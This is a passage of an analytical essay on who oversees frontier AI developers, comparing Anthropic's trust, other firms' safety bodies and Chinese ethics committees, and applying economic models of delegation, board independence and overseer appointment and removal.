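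A report requires outside review only if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research, and if its public version omits something important to judging the risk. The trust can decide by itself that the public version omits too much, but it can't decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold. It can still request a review whether or not the model has crossed it.

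The process can also be slow. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the officer may have acted on the report by the time the reviewers comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

Employees provide another check, because at least 200 of them must receive each final report without redactions and can notice if the public version is misleading. Before July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to see the unredacted report. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. With about 5,300 employees at the end of September, the new minimum was less than 4% of the staff. Employees can also report violations anonymously, and at least one director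 must receive any complaint about the officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of reported violations, but the policy does not require one for the trust.

The trust has less power over changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the trustees could not formally have blocked the change. If they objected strongly enough, they could have replaced directors, but that would have been a drastic response to a consultation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that critics raised the dropped promise again on the eve of the listing, when they declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

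### What the trustees are known to have done

The trustees' visible decisions are their appointments of directors and fellow trustees. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had twice formally requested a delay, but there is no equivalent testimony about the trustees. They may have been more active than they appear, since advice to a board is normally private. They may also rarely need to make threats because they can replace most of the directors.

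At least one outside evaluator, METR, has examined Anthropic's reasoning. In October 2026 it questioned the method behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It isn't clear whether the trustees asked for that assessment.

It is also unclear what part the trustees played in November's decision to delay training. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He announced the delay eleven days later, which was a welcome sign that he meant it. We would have learned more about Anthropic's governance if the trustees had overruled a reluctant chief executive.

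### DeepMind's search for independence

The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted something like Anthropic's trust years earlier. Google agreed at the time of the sale to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed its members. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a separate agreement would put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

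Anthropic's founders wrote the first version of their trust into the documents for their first large funding round, in 2021, when any investor who disliked the idea could put the money elsewhere. DeepMind, by contrast, was negotiating with a company that had already bought it.

On 26 March 2019, Google also announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The dispute had little to do with the safety of any AI system, but a council with secure terms and a clear legal basis might have survived it.

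Google DeepMind now relies on internal councils. Its co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Under the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google can make the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

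Formally, this is a stronger power over a single release than Anthropic's trustees have. But the people who exercise it work for Google, whose management can change the councils' members and rules. The councils can add expertise and slow down a hasty team, but they are unlikely to resist the head of the company for long.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates. Staff must first explain how they have reduced a model's risk and why its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework makes clear who is responsible for the decision, but it does not make them independent.

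Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the release of powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta's own leaders also rate the model's risk. The company says it will not release a model whose risk it rates as high and can't reduce, and will stop developing one whose risk is critical.

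Meta has shown that it can set up a more independent body. A separate trust funds its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta promises to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board has no such authority over AI models. Meta loses almost nothing by complying with a ruling on one post, but it would lose far more if a body with the same protections could hold back a new model.

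Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so investors can't force him to take either more risks or fewer. The Straits Times notes that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Anthropic's founders have similar protection from investors on general shareholder votes. The main structural difference is that a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

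xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, whose own listing left power concentrated in Musk's hands. It began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied mainly on numerical tests. One condition for release was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in a particular honesty test. The company also said that it intended to make named employees responsible for particular risks. This is closer to a fixed rule than to an overseer with judgement, and a model that lied 49% of the time could satisfy the rule.

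### China's ethics committees

In China, trial measures that took effect in December 2023 require companies doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up ethics review committees. Each committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the company, who serve terms of up to five years. Some sensitive projects also need a second review by outside experts. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a developer usually has to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator.

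DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading developers, were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, including one to assign teams to manage safety risks. Zhipu had earlier joined Western firms at a summit in Seoul in promising to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks within those limits. Someone inside the company still has to be able to enforce such a promise.

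Chinese developers' ethics committees have a legal basis that no American developer's council has. But the company appoints the members, and the rules concern the ethics of research projects more than the catastrophic risks of a finished model. At firms like DeepSeek, which often publish their models' weights, a committee also has to act before release, because nobody can withdraw published copies. The government is a stronger check on Chinese developers, and it can stop a product for its own reasons, including political ones.

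The table compares these bodies with OpenAI's committee. It shows formal powers, which a body may be unable or unwilling to use.

| Body | Who appoints | Money interest | Power to stop a release | Publication of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company; one member's firm is a major customer | Yes | Not routine; two delays emerged in court |
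| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | None | Only through directors; must approve risk reports that depend largely on comparison with rivals | Appointments |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board appoints the chief executive; the officer is a member of staff | Very large shareholdings among the founders who have held these posts | Yes | Risk reports, with redactions |
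| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Management | Members are company employees | Yes, under internal rules | Safety information about models, but not the councils' deliberations |
| Microsoft: responsible executives | Management | Company employees | Yes | No regular account of refusals |
| Meta: leadership team | Management | Company employees | Yes | No regular account of refusals |
| xAI: employees responsible for particular risks | Management | Company employees | No separate power specified | No regular account of refusals |
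| Chinese developers: ethics review committees | The company, with some outside members | Mixed | Can reject research projects | Reports to the authorities |

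## How far should an overseer's views differ from the firm's?

Political scientists' standard advice about delegation, known as the ally principle, is to choose the person whose aims are closest to your own, other things equal. For example, a legislator who wants cleaner rivers should pick an official who wants them just as clean as the legislator does, because a stricter official will close too many factories and a more lenient one will close too few.

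How far the views of an AI developer's overseer should differ from the firm's depends on who chooses the overseer. In the earlier example, the overseer who agrees most with the firm stops at a 5% accident risk, and the one who agrees most with the public stops at 1%. An overseer who agrees completely with the public can therefore disagree a good deal with the firm.

"Other things equal" is an important condition. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that many standard results about delegation depend on the rarely discussed assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the delegate picks. They also considered the cost of acquiring expertise, monitoring delegates and the need for commitment. Someone might reasonably pass over her closest ally because the ally knows too little, or because she needs others to expect more caution than she would show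 herself, as the government does in Rogoff's model. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, showed that even in quite simple models a closer ally isn't always better when delegates have a moderate bias.

### What managers tell a cautious committee

A committee of outsiders learns about a model largely from the people who want to release it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed party will reveal to a decision-maker with different aims. The informed party divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth.

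Suppose the danger of a new model, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the managers know it. A committee with the public's aims decides how much precaution to require and wants it to equal x. The managers want a little less, x − b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the precaution required and the amount it wants. If the committee believed exact figures from the managers, they would understate the danger by b, so the committee can't take such figures at face value.

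Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the managers call the danger either "mild" or "serious", and switch from one word to the other at a level c. The committee responds to each word with the average danger it implies, which is c/2 for "mild" and (1 + c)/2 for "serious". At exactly c, the managers must be indifferent between those responses, so the precaution they want has to lie midway between them:

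c − b = c/2 + 1/4, and therefore c = 1/2 + 2b

If the gap b is 1/10, the managers call everything up to 0.7 mild. If b is 1/4, they call everything mild, and the committee learns nothing. Smaller gaps allow more categories, each narrower than the one below it by 4b.

| Gap between managers and committee, b | Distinct messages | Dividing points | Committee's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
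| 1/25 | 4 | 0.49, 0.82 and 0.99 | 16% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.70 | 37% |
| 1/4 | 1 | None | 100% |

The last column compares the variance of the danger after the briefing with its variance before. It assumes the most informative briefing possible for each gap, but the two sides may end up with a less informative one.

The committee knows what the managers mean by "mild", so its estimates are right on average, but it loses detail, especially about the less dangerous models. When b is 1/25, the lowest category covers almost half the range of danger and the highest only 1% of it. A warning from managers who want to launch is therefore more precise than a reassurance. The managers also lose from the vagueness, because the committee sometimes demands more precaution than it would want if it knew the truth. They would do better to commit to candor before seeing the test results, but once they have seen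 them they are tempted to understate the danger.

Briefings can be even less useful when the committee can only approve or refuse, because it may give every recommended model the same answer regardless of its risk. Suppose a model's accident risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 6%, and the managers recommend every model with a risk below 5%. The recommended models have an average risk of 2.5%. A committee that wants to approve only models below 1%, but can't check the risks itself, will refuse them all, including a model with a risk of 0.2%. If the managers instead recommended only models below 1.8%, the average would be 0.9%, and the committee would do best to approve every one.

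An overseer who stops at 0.33% could rely on recommendations only from managers who stop at about 0.67% or lower. The more cautious the overseer is, the more she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the managers' word.

In practice, managers hand over test results, and they risk their careers if they lie. Crawford and Sobel's result applies to claims the listener can't check, such as a manager's impression that a strange result was a fluke. A committee that can inspect the evidence can differ much more from the managers and still learn a good deal.

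### Friendlier boards

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises the chief executive and sometimes overrules him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also gives the directors more reason to intervene. In the model, a chief executive who greatly values control confides in the board only if its independence is below a certain level, and otherwise tells it nothing. Shareholders may then do best with a somewhat friendlier board, one more reluctant to overrule him.

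How far an overseer's views should differ from the firm's depends on how much the chief executive minds losing control. If he minds only slightly, the shareholders can choose a fully independent board and he will still confide in it. If he minds more, they may gain by choosing a friendlier one. If he minds a great deal, a board friendly enough for him to confide in would lose more in oversight than it gained in information, so the shareholders may do better to choose full independence and accept his silence, unless the board has almost no other way to learn what he knows.

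Friendliness also works only if the chief executive wants the board's advice. The head of a leading AI developer may learn little about AI from a committee of generalists, and so have little reason to confide in them. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, found that this problem grows when a chief executive can privately consult an AI system. In their model, shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which makes the chief executive harder to dismiss and lowers the firm's value when AI mainly replaces the board's advice. Giving directors AI tools only partly offsets this, unless the tools help them considerably more than they help the chief executive.

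Another possibility is to separate advice from oversight, as some European countries do with two-tier boards. The chief executive can then seek advice from one group without informing the group that might overrule him. An AI developer could leave strategic advice to the company's board and oversight to a safety committee, although this would achieve little if the same people sat on both. Separation improves advice more reliably than oversight, because the safety committee still needs information from the chief executive.

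Adams and Ferreira also judged boards by how well they serve shareholders. A friendly board that increases profits may still be bad for the outsiders who would suffer from an accident.

### Letting the managers decide

If a committee knows much less than the managers, it might consider letting them decide. In the earlier example, the managers would then use everything they knew but choose a level of precaution that is too low by b. The committee's loss would be b², which is small if b is small.

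| Gap, b | Committee asks, then decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 16% | 2% |
| 1/10 | 37% | 12% |
| 1/4 | 100% | 75% |

The figures are the committee's expected loss as a share of its loss if it decided with no information. Even when b is 1/4 and the managers' reports are worthless, the committee would do better to let the managers decide. It would do better to decide with no information only when b is more than about 0.29. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that delegating to an informed party is better than asking for its advice, unless the conflict between the two is too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

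Dessein also found cases in which an intermediary should decide. When b is 1/4, an overseer whose aims are halfway between the managers' and the committee's gets two distinct messages from the managers instead of one. Her decisions reduce the committee's loss to 62.5% of what it would be if the committee decided, which is also lower than if the managers decided. The public can therefore gain from an overseer less cautious than itself if she has to rely on what managers tell her. Rogoff recommended the opposite because his central banker could observe economic shocks directly.

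Dessein also showed that keeping a veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. I would count a catastrophic AI accident as extreme, since outsiders could bear nearly all the harm. The example above also favours delegation because it limits how bad a mistake can be and leaves the committee no alternative but to guess, whereas a safety committee that doesn't believe a briefing can order more tests.

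### Different beliefs and different values

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows that differences in beliefs and differences in values have different effects on how hard an adviser looks for evidence.

Suppose the head of a developer expects a new model to need no delay, while an adviser expects it to need ten months. Both want the delay to match what the model needs, and both measure the loss from an error as the square of its size in months. They also agree that a test's result should get a weight of 0.8 and their prior opinions a weight of 0.2. Without the test, the head chooses no delay, which the adviser considers ten months too short. With the test, their estimates will be two months apart, whatever the result. For the adviser, the test cuts the expected loss due to their disagreement from 100 to 4, so he has a strong reason to get it done.

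Now suppose they have the same beliefs, but the adviser always wants ten months more than the developer because he minds accidents more. They will still be ten months apart after the test, so he doesn't expect the result to bring the developer closer to his view, though he may want it for its own sake.

In general, the gap that remains after the evidence arrives is (1 − ρ)μ + b, where μ is the difference in beliefs, b is the difference in values, and ρ is the weight both people put on the evidence. Better evidence shrinks the first term but not the second. Good evidence could in principle bring Christiano and OpenAI's executives closer, since his published worries are mostly about likelihood.

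The adviser in Che and Kartik's model can't fake evidence, but he can withhold it. If he is worried about an AI model, he may not report a reassuring test result. The developer knows this, so if the adviser brings no evidence, she suspects he found something reassuring and becomes less willing to wait. Her suspicion gives him another reason to look for evidence he can show her.

Che and Kartik found that some difference in beliefs is always better than none. When the difference is small, the adviser withholds very little, and the extra effort outweighs the lost information. They found no such guarantee for differences in values. In one numerical example, a small difference in values made the decision-maker worse off than a like-minded adviser would, but a large enough one made her better off.

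These benefits depend on the adviser having to persuade someone. If he can impose a ten-month delay himself, he has less reason to find out whether the model needs one. Che and Kartik concluded that a decision-maker who delegates the decision should choose someone like-minded, but that she does better to keep the decision and choose an adviser whose views differ slightly from her own. A worried researcher may therefore do more good as an investigator who has to convince a committee than as the only person with a veto.

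Ball and Gao (2024) studied another way to motivate a biased delegate, which is to rule out some intermediate decisions. An overseer who hasn't studied a model might be comfortable ordering a token two-week delay. If she can only approve the release or hold it for three months, she has more reason to find out which is right.

Disagreement can also improve the decisions of the person in charge. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar studied a manager who chooses a project and a subordinate who carries it out. If the subordinate has different preferences and works less hard on projects he doubts, the manager has to pay more attention to the evidence and less to her own favourites. He also finds her choice more convincing, because he knows she had a reason to consider his doubts. But he may work less hard when she overrules his preference.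 AI developers depend on staff who can easily find other jobs, so safety-minded engineers may influence a launch even without formal authority.

### Officials with a deliberate bias

In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argued that public officials should often be biased for or against the people they deal with. He considered officials who care about their work and asked which kind would try hardest to reach an accurate decision.

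The answer depends on whether the official's clients want accuracy. Patients want heart surgery only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about them will diagnose carefully. People who cheat on their taxes benefit from careless inspectors, so a tax office should hire inspectors with little sympathy for them. Complaints can also affect whether clients want accuracy, as Prendergast's 2004 draft explains. Clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when she wrongly approves it. Since their complaints can correct only the mistakes that hurt them, clients may prefer an official who makes many.

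An AI developer falls between the patient and the tax cheat. In the previous example, the firm gained 9 from releasing a model with a 0.5% risk and 4 from releasing one with a 3% risk. If each model is equally likely and nobody corrects mistakes, a careful review helps the firm more by clearing the first than it hurts the firm by stopping the second, so a sympathetic overseer will work hard. But if nobody ever catches a wrongful approval, and the firm can get wrongful refusals reversed more than five-ninths of the time, careful work hurts the firm on average, and an overseer hostile to its interests will work harder.

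Developers are well informed and can complain effectively, which favours a hostile overseer, but a sympathetic one has the advantage that outsiders struggle to tell whether a refusal was wrong. The case for hostility would be much clearer if the more dangerous model were also the more profitable one.

Prendergast's officials also have to report what they find. A hostile overseer with a veto but no such duty could refuse everything without doing any work. Hostility to a firm is also different from concern about accidents, so an overseer who simply dislikes the firm might be a poor judge of which models are dangerous.

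People with the right bias may be hard to recruit. Prendergast found that if candidates' views vary enough and employers can't observe them, a job can attract both the most and the least suitable people, while those in between go elsewhere. The least suitable want the job because it lets them work against its purpose. A safety committee might similarly attract both people who think developers are reckless and people who think safety rules are ruinous. In the 2004 draft, Prendergast adds that higher pay can attract candidates who don't care either way. A long public record on AI risk would make these candidates easier to tell apart.

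### Who gets an office with a veto

A firm may appoint a less cautious overseer if the position carries a veto. It can tolerate a very worried adviser because it can ignore her, but a worried person with a veto could cost it billions of dollars. Comparing the same cautious overseer with and without a veto may therefore overstate the veto's benefit.

Suppose a firm that stops models with risks above 5% would accept an adviser whose limit is 1%, but would give a veto only to someone whose limit is 4%. The veto-holder blocks models with risks between 4% and 5%. The adviser objects to every model between 1% and 5%, and the firm listens to some of her objections. If the models' risks are spread evenly over that range, the adviser stops more models than the veto-holder as long as the firm listens more than a quarter of the time. The veto-holder is more useful if the firm rarely listens, or if the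 models between 4% and 5% matter most.

A firm that picks overseers it expects not to cause trouble can end up with a review body that is less skilled as well as less cautious. It might pass over a researcher who would have found a serious fault, and overseers can't use a veto to stop a problem they don't notice.

This selection effect makes it hard to learn from existing boards. In a survey of research on company boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress that who sits on a board and what it does are closely connected, and that many findings reflect both. If committees with vetoes refused few models, the veto might be deterring bad proposals, or the firms might have chosen agreeable members.

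The effect is weaker when the firm doesn't control the appointment, and it takes time to appear if a sitting overseer gains new powers. For example, a worried adviser who gets a veto halfway through a five-year term will keep her views, but the firm may choose her successor more carefully.

### Choosing a committee

How far the committee's views should differ from the firm's depends on how the committee gets its information. If it can check the evidence, the public would want members who weigh accidents as heavily as the public does. More caution than that needs a further justification, such as Rogoff's. If the committee must rely on managers' reports, a somewhat smaller difference may produce better decisions, though giving the committee its own evidence seems better than making it less cautious. These models can't supply a threshold for a real company because nobody can yet measure the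 risks or the preferences precisely enough.

Members don't all need the same views. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* notes that politicians usually delegate to institutions whose members have differing preferences, and finds that hierarchy within an institution can be enough to undermine the ally principle. A committee that decides by majority vote raises a similar difficulty. Suppose four members would block a model at a 3% risk and a fifth at 0.3%. The fifth can't block a model with a 2% risk unless she persuades two colleagues. If the public wants the committee to block models at 1%, at least three of the five members have to share roughly that view.

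By contrast, a review body may need only one or two members with unusual beliefs, because they can persuade the others with evidence. A member who expects more danger than her colleagues has a reason to look for evidence of it, and she has to show it to them to win the vote. A member who expects less danger has a reason to look for evidence in the firm's favour that the others have missed. Before the tests, each could write down which results would change their mind. If they still disagree after seeing those results, the dispute is probably about values, and more testing is unlikely to settle it.

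At least some members need enough technical knowledge to question a test and recognise when a summary has left something out. The committee can then check some of the managers' claims, and executives have a better reason to seek its advice. But a committee of only AI researchers might share the profession's blind spots, and many of its members would have friends at the firms they oversee or later work there. People who have run hospitals or investigated air crashes could bring experience of stopping something when the evidence was incomplete and everyone else wanted to continue.

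## Who should appoint overseers, and who should be able to remove them?

A firm that can appoint an overseer can usually dismiss them too. A developer tempted to release a risky model may be just as tempted to replace the trustee who objects. McCallum (1995) raised this difficulty about central banks in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He argued that a government that can't bind itself to low inflation can't bind itself to honour a contract with its central bank either, so such contracts "merely relocate" the commitment problem.

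McCallum also thought economists had exaggerated the problem, because a central bank that understands the temptation can resist it. A chief executive may be able to do the same, but outsiders can't observe that resolve in advance, and the next chief executive may not share it.

In Rogoff's account of central banks, opponents of a reversal can use procedure to stall it. The same may be true at AI developers. Releasing a model may need only a signature, while removing a trustee might need a vote, a stated reason and a court hearing. These obstacles are effective only if someone challenges the firm when it tries to get around them.

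### Who would defend a safety body?

In *Declarations Are Not Enough*, Posen (1995) argued that a central bank's legal independence lasts only where some group is ready to defend it. He thought bankers usually defended it, because inflation hurts them and they lobby well. To test this, he scored countries on four features that should make bankers more united or more influential: banks that combine several kinds of financial business, bank supervision by an agency other than the central bank, a federal system of government, and a legislature with few parties.

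Posen compared these scores with the record of 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a rise of nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation in legal independence, and with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. After he controlled for the score, legal independence had no significant link with inflation. His index measures the conditions for effective lobbying rather than the lobbying itself, and 17 countries is a small sample. Posen still thought that low inflation needed both an independent central bank and a group that wanted it to succeed.

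It isn't clear who would play the bankers' role for an AI safety body. Staff are best placed, since they understand the risks and are hard to replace. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and many employees of AI developers hold shares in their employer. Customers mostly want the next model. The public would bear most of the harm from an accident, but hardly anyone follows appointments to a company's safety committee.

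Regulators have legal powers and, at least in California, some willingness to use them, but their attention depends on elections and budgets. They can defend only the rules they know about, so a safety body would be easier to defend if its founding documents were public and the firm had to announce any attempt to change its membership or powers.

Posen also expected bankers to defend a central bank less reliably if it regulated them, because they would have other disputes with it. His evidence was mixed, but the same effect is plausible in AI. A committee that both judges models and disciplines researchers may lose the support of those researchers, who are the allies it needs most.

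### Four ways to appoint

A chief executive probably knows who the best candidates are, but also which of them would be inconvenient. Caputo proposed requiring OpenAI's chief executive to get the board's approval for appointments to the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. Directors could then reject a bad candidate, but they still couldn't appoint anyone the chief executive hadn't put forward.

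The board could appoint the overseers. This works well if the directors are independent of management, but badly if they have just approved a budget that depends on an early launch. Directors may also look for people like themselves. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, has argued that AI companies need directors with more "cognitive distance" from the people building the technology, Board Agenda reported in December 2023. He thought the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts to have that distance, and that the more business-minded board that followed might also have too little.

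Sitting members can choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This prevents the firm from filling the body with friends, but nobody else can step in if the members choose badly, so a blind spot in the original group may last for decades.

An outside authority could appoint some or all of the members. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warned in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this doesn't guarantee independence, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. A government that wants to beat China to a new capability might also choose overseers less cautious than the firm would.

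Each appointment method fails in a different way, which is a reason to combine them. On a committee of five, the board might choose two members, the sitting members two, and an outside authority one. The firm would find this less convenient than choosing all five, and the members might quarrel more, but no appointer could choose or replace a majority alone.

### Keeping an overseer in office

More broadly, Caputo proposed that AI developers borrow from America's independent agencies, such as the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He wanted safety staff as well as directors to be protected from removal, and internal safety teams to report directly to the board. He accepted that this would add friction and cost money, and thought companies would still need outside regulation.

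The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally fill two seats. If a five-member safety committee had five-year terms, with one ending each year, a hostile appointer who filled every seat would need three years to replace a majority. If all five terms ended on the same day, the appointer could replace the whole committee then.

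A fourteen-year term is probably too long for AI. Someone who took office in 2021 would have been an expert on pre-ChatGPT systems and would serve until 2035. A term needs to outlast a funding round, a share listing and a few generations of models, and five years would be enough. The term should not be renewable, because a member who hopes for a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it.

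Removal only for cause means the appointer must show misconduct or a similar failing, and can't dismiss someone over a disagreement. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not protect the FTC's commissioners in this way and allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). One of Caputo's two models has therefore lost the protection he wanted to copy.

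In Trump v. Cook, the Supreme Court preserved Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause by five votes to four. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the governors, in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies the allegations and says Trump wants to force interest rates down. The Court let her stay while she fights the dismissal. It held that a governor must receive notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that courts can review the president's reasons (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It did not fully define cause or decide whether Cook's alleged conduct would qualify.

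Chief Justice Roberts noted that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook if he gave proper notice, and by August the White House had begun to do so, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). In October Trump set up a panel of his chief economic adviser and two other administration officials to consider the case. Cook has refused to appear, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. The closed hearing is due on 14 December, according to National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*.

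Slaughter doesn't prevent a company from protecting its own overseers, because the case concerned the president's constitutional power over federal officials. A developer can still specify in its charter or contracts that overseers may be removed only for cause. But if Congress created a federal AI regulator, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. The Court justified the Federal Reserve's exception by pointing to national banks from the country's earliest decades, and an AI regulator would have no comparable historical precedent.

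Cook's case also suggests some rules for removing a company's overseers. Disagreement about a model's risk should not count as cause. Someone other than the chief executive should choose the people who hear the case, and the overseer should stay in office, with legal costs paid, until they decide. Otherwise a firm could search an overseer's past for an unrelated fault and then choose who judges it. A firm still needs a way to remove an overseer who leaks secrets or never turns up.

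The same protections would matter for staff. If OpenAI had needed to show cause before it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it would have had to tell them what they were accused of and let a neutral person hear their answers. OpenAI might still have dismissed them, but their former colleagues would have had a better idea of what the company punishes.

Cutting overseers' funding is a less visible way to remove them. The Federal Reserve funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds, so Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget. A safety body that costs $20 million a year could live on an endowment of $500 million if it spent 4% annually. Neither the endowment nor members' pay should include the developer's shares, because the body and its members would then gain financially whenever they approved a popular model.

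A job offer can influence an overseer as much as a threat can. Nguyen and colleagues want rules that make evaluating AI a profession rather than a step toward a job at a developer. Barring overseers from working for any developer for two years after they leave would help, but few people outside the industry can judge the strongest models, and those who can might not accept the post with that restriction. Paying them during those two years would be a small expense compared with the harm a bad decision could do.

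### Guardians who do too much

Strong protections can also keep a bad overseer in office. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) studies what it calls self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. It found such guardians at only three firms where the mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

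When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would hold nine of the eleven seats on the Ben & Jerry's board. These directors elected one another, and Unilever could not remove them. The board looked after the brand and the company's social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. According to the board, it once persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

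In July 2021 the board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected. Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever shares, investors and customers protested, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in both Israel and the occupied territory, and the directors sued. By the end of 2025 Unilever had spun off its whole ice cream business.

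Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They interpret OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman the same way. The directors endangered the investors' money, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who answer to nobody can do too much as well as too little.

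Two failures are a small sample, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, so the board may not have caused all of the fall in Unilever's value. The board's decision backfired because Unilever kept the legal power to get around it. A supporter of strong guardians could argue that these guardians had too little power or too vague a mandate. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israel decision fell outside the historical mission the board was meant to protect. A narrower mandate, and a quick way to get a ruling on what it covered, might have prevented much of the damage.

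The warning still applies to AI. A safety committee might decide that "safety" includes a customer's politics, or the effect of AI on employment, and use a veto meant for catastrophes to settle those questions. If it did this often, even people who worry about catastrophes might stop defending the committee.

### A right to dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter think investors should prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust, a power they call a kill switch. They expect it to deter the trustees from acting unreasonably. They doubt investors would use it if humanity really were in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention.

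That second expectation is the weak point. In the earlier example, a release with a 3% accident risk meant a gain of 4 for the firm and a loss of 24 for everyone else. Investors who cared only about returns would consider guardians who blocked it unreasonable, even though the public needed them to block it. Those investors may sincerely believe that the danger is small. The trustees would know this when they decided how hard to push.

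Fried and Reiter accept that the kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They write mainly about the risk to investors, and say they don't know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were fully protected. They wrote before Anthropic's listing, which apparently left the kill switch with the founders and employees, who may care more about the mission than ordinary investors do.

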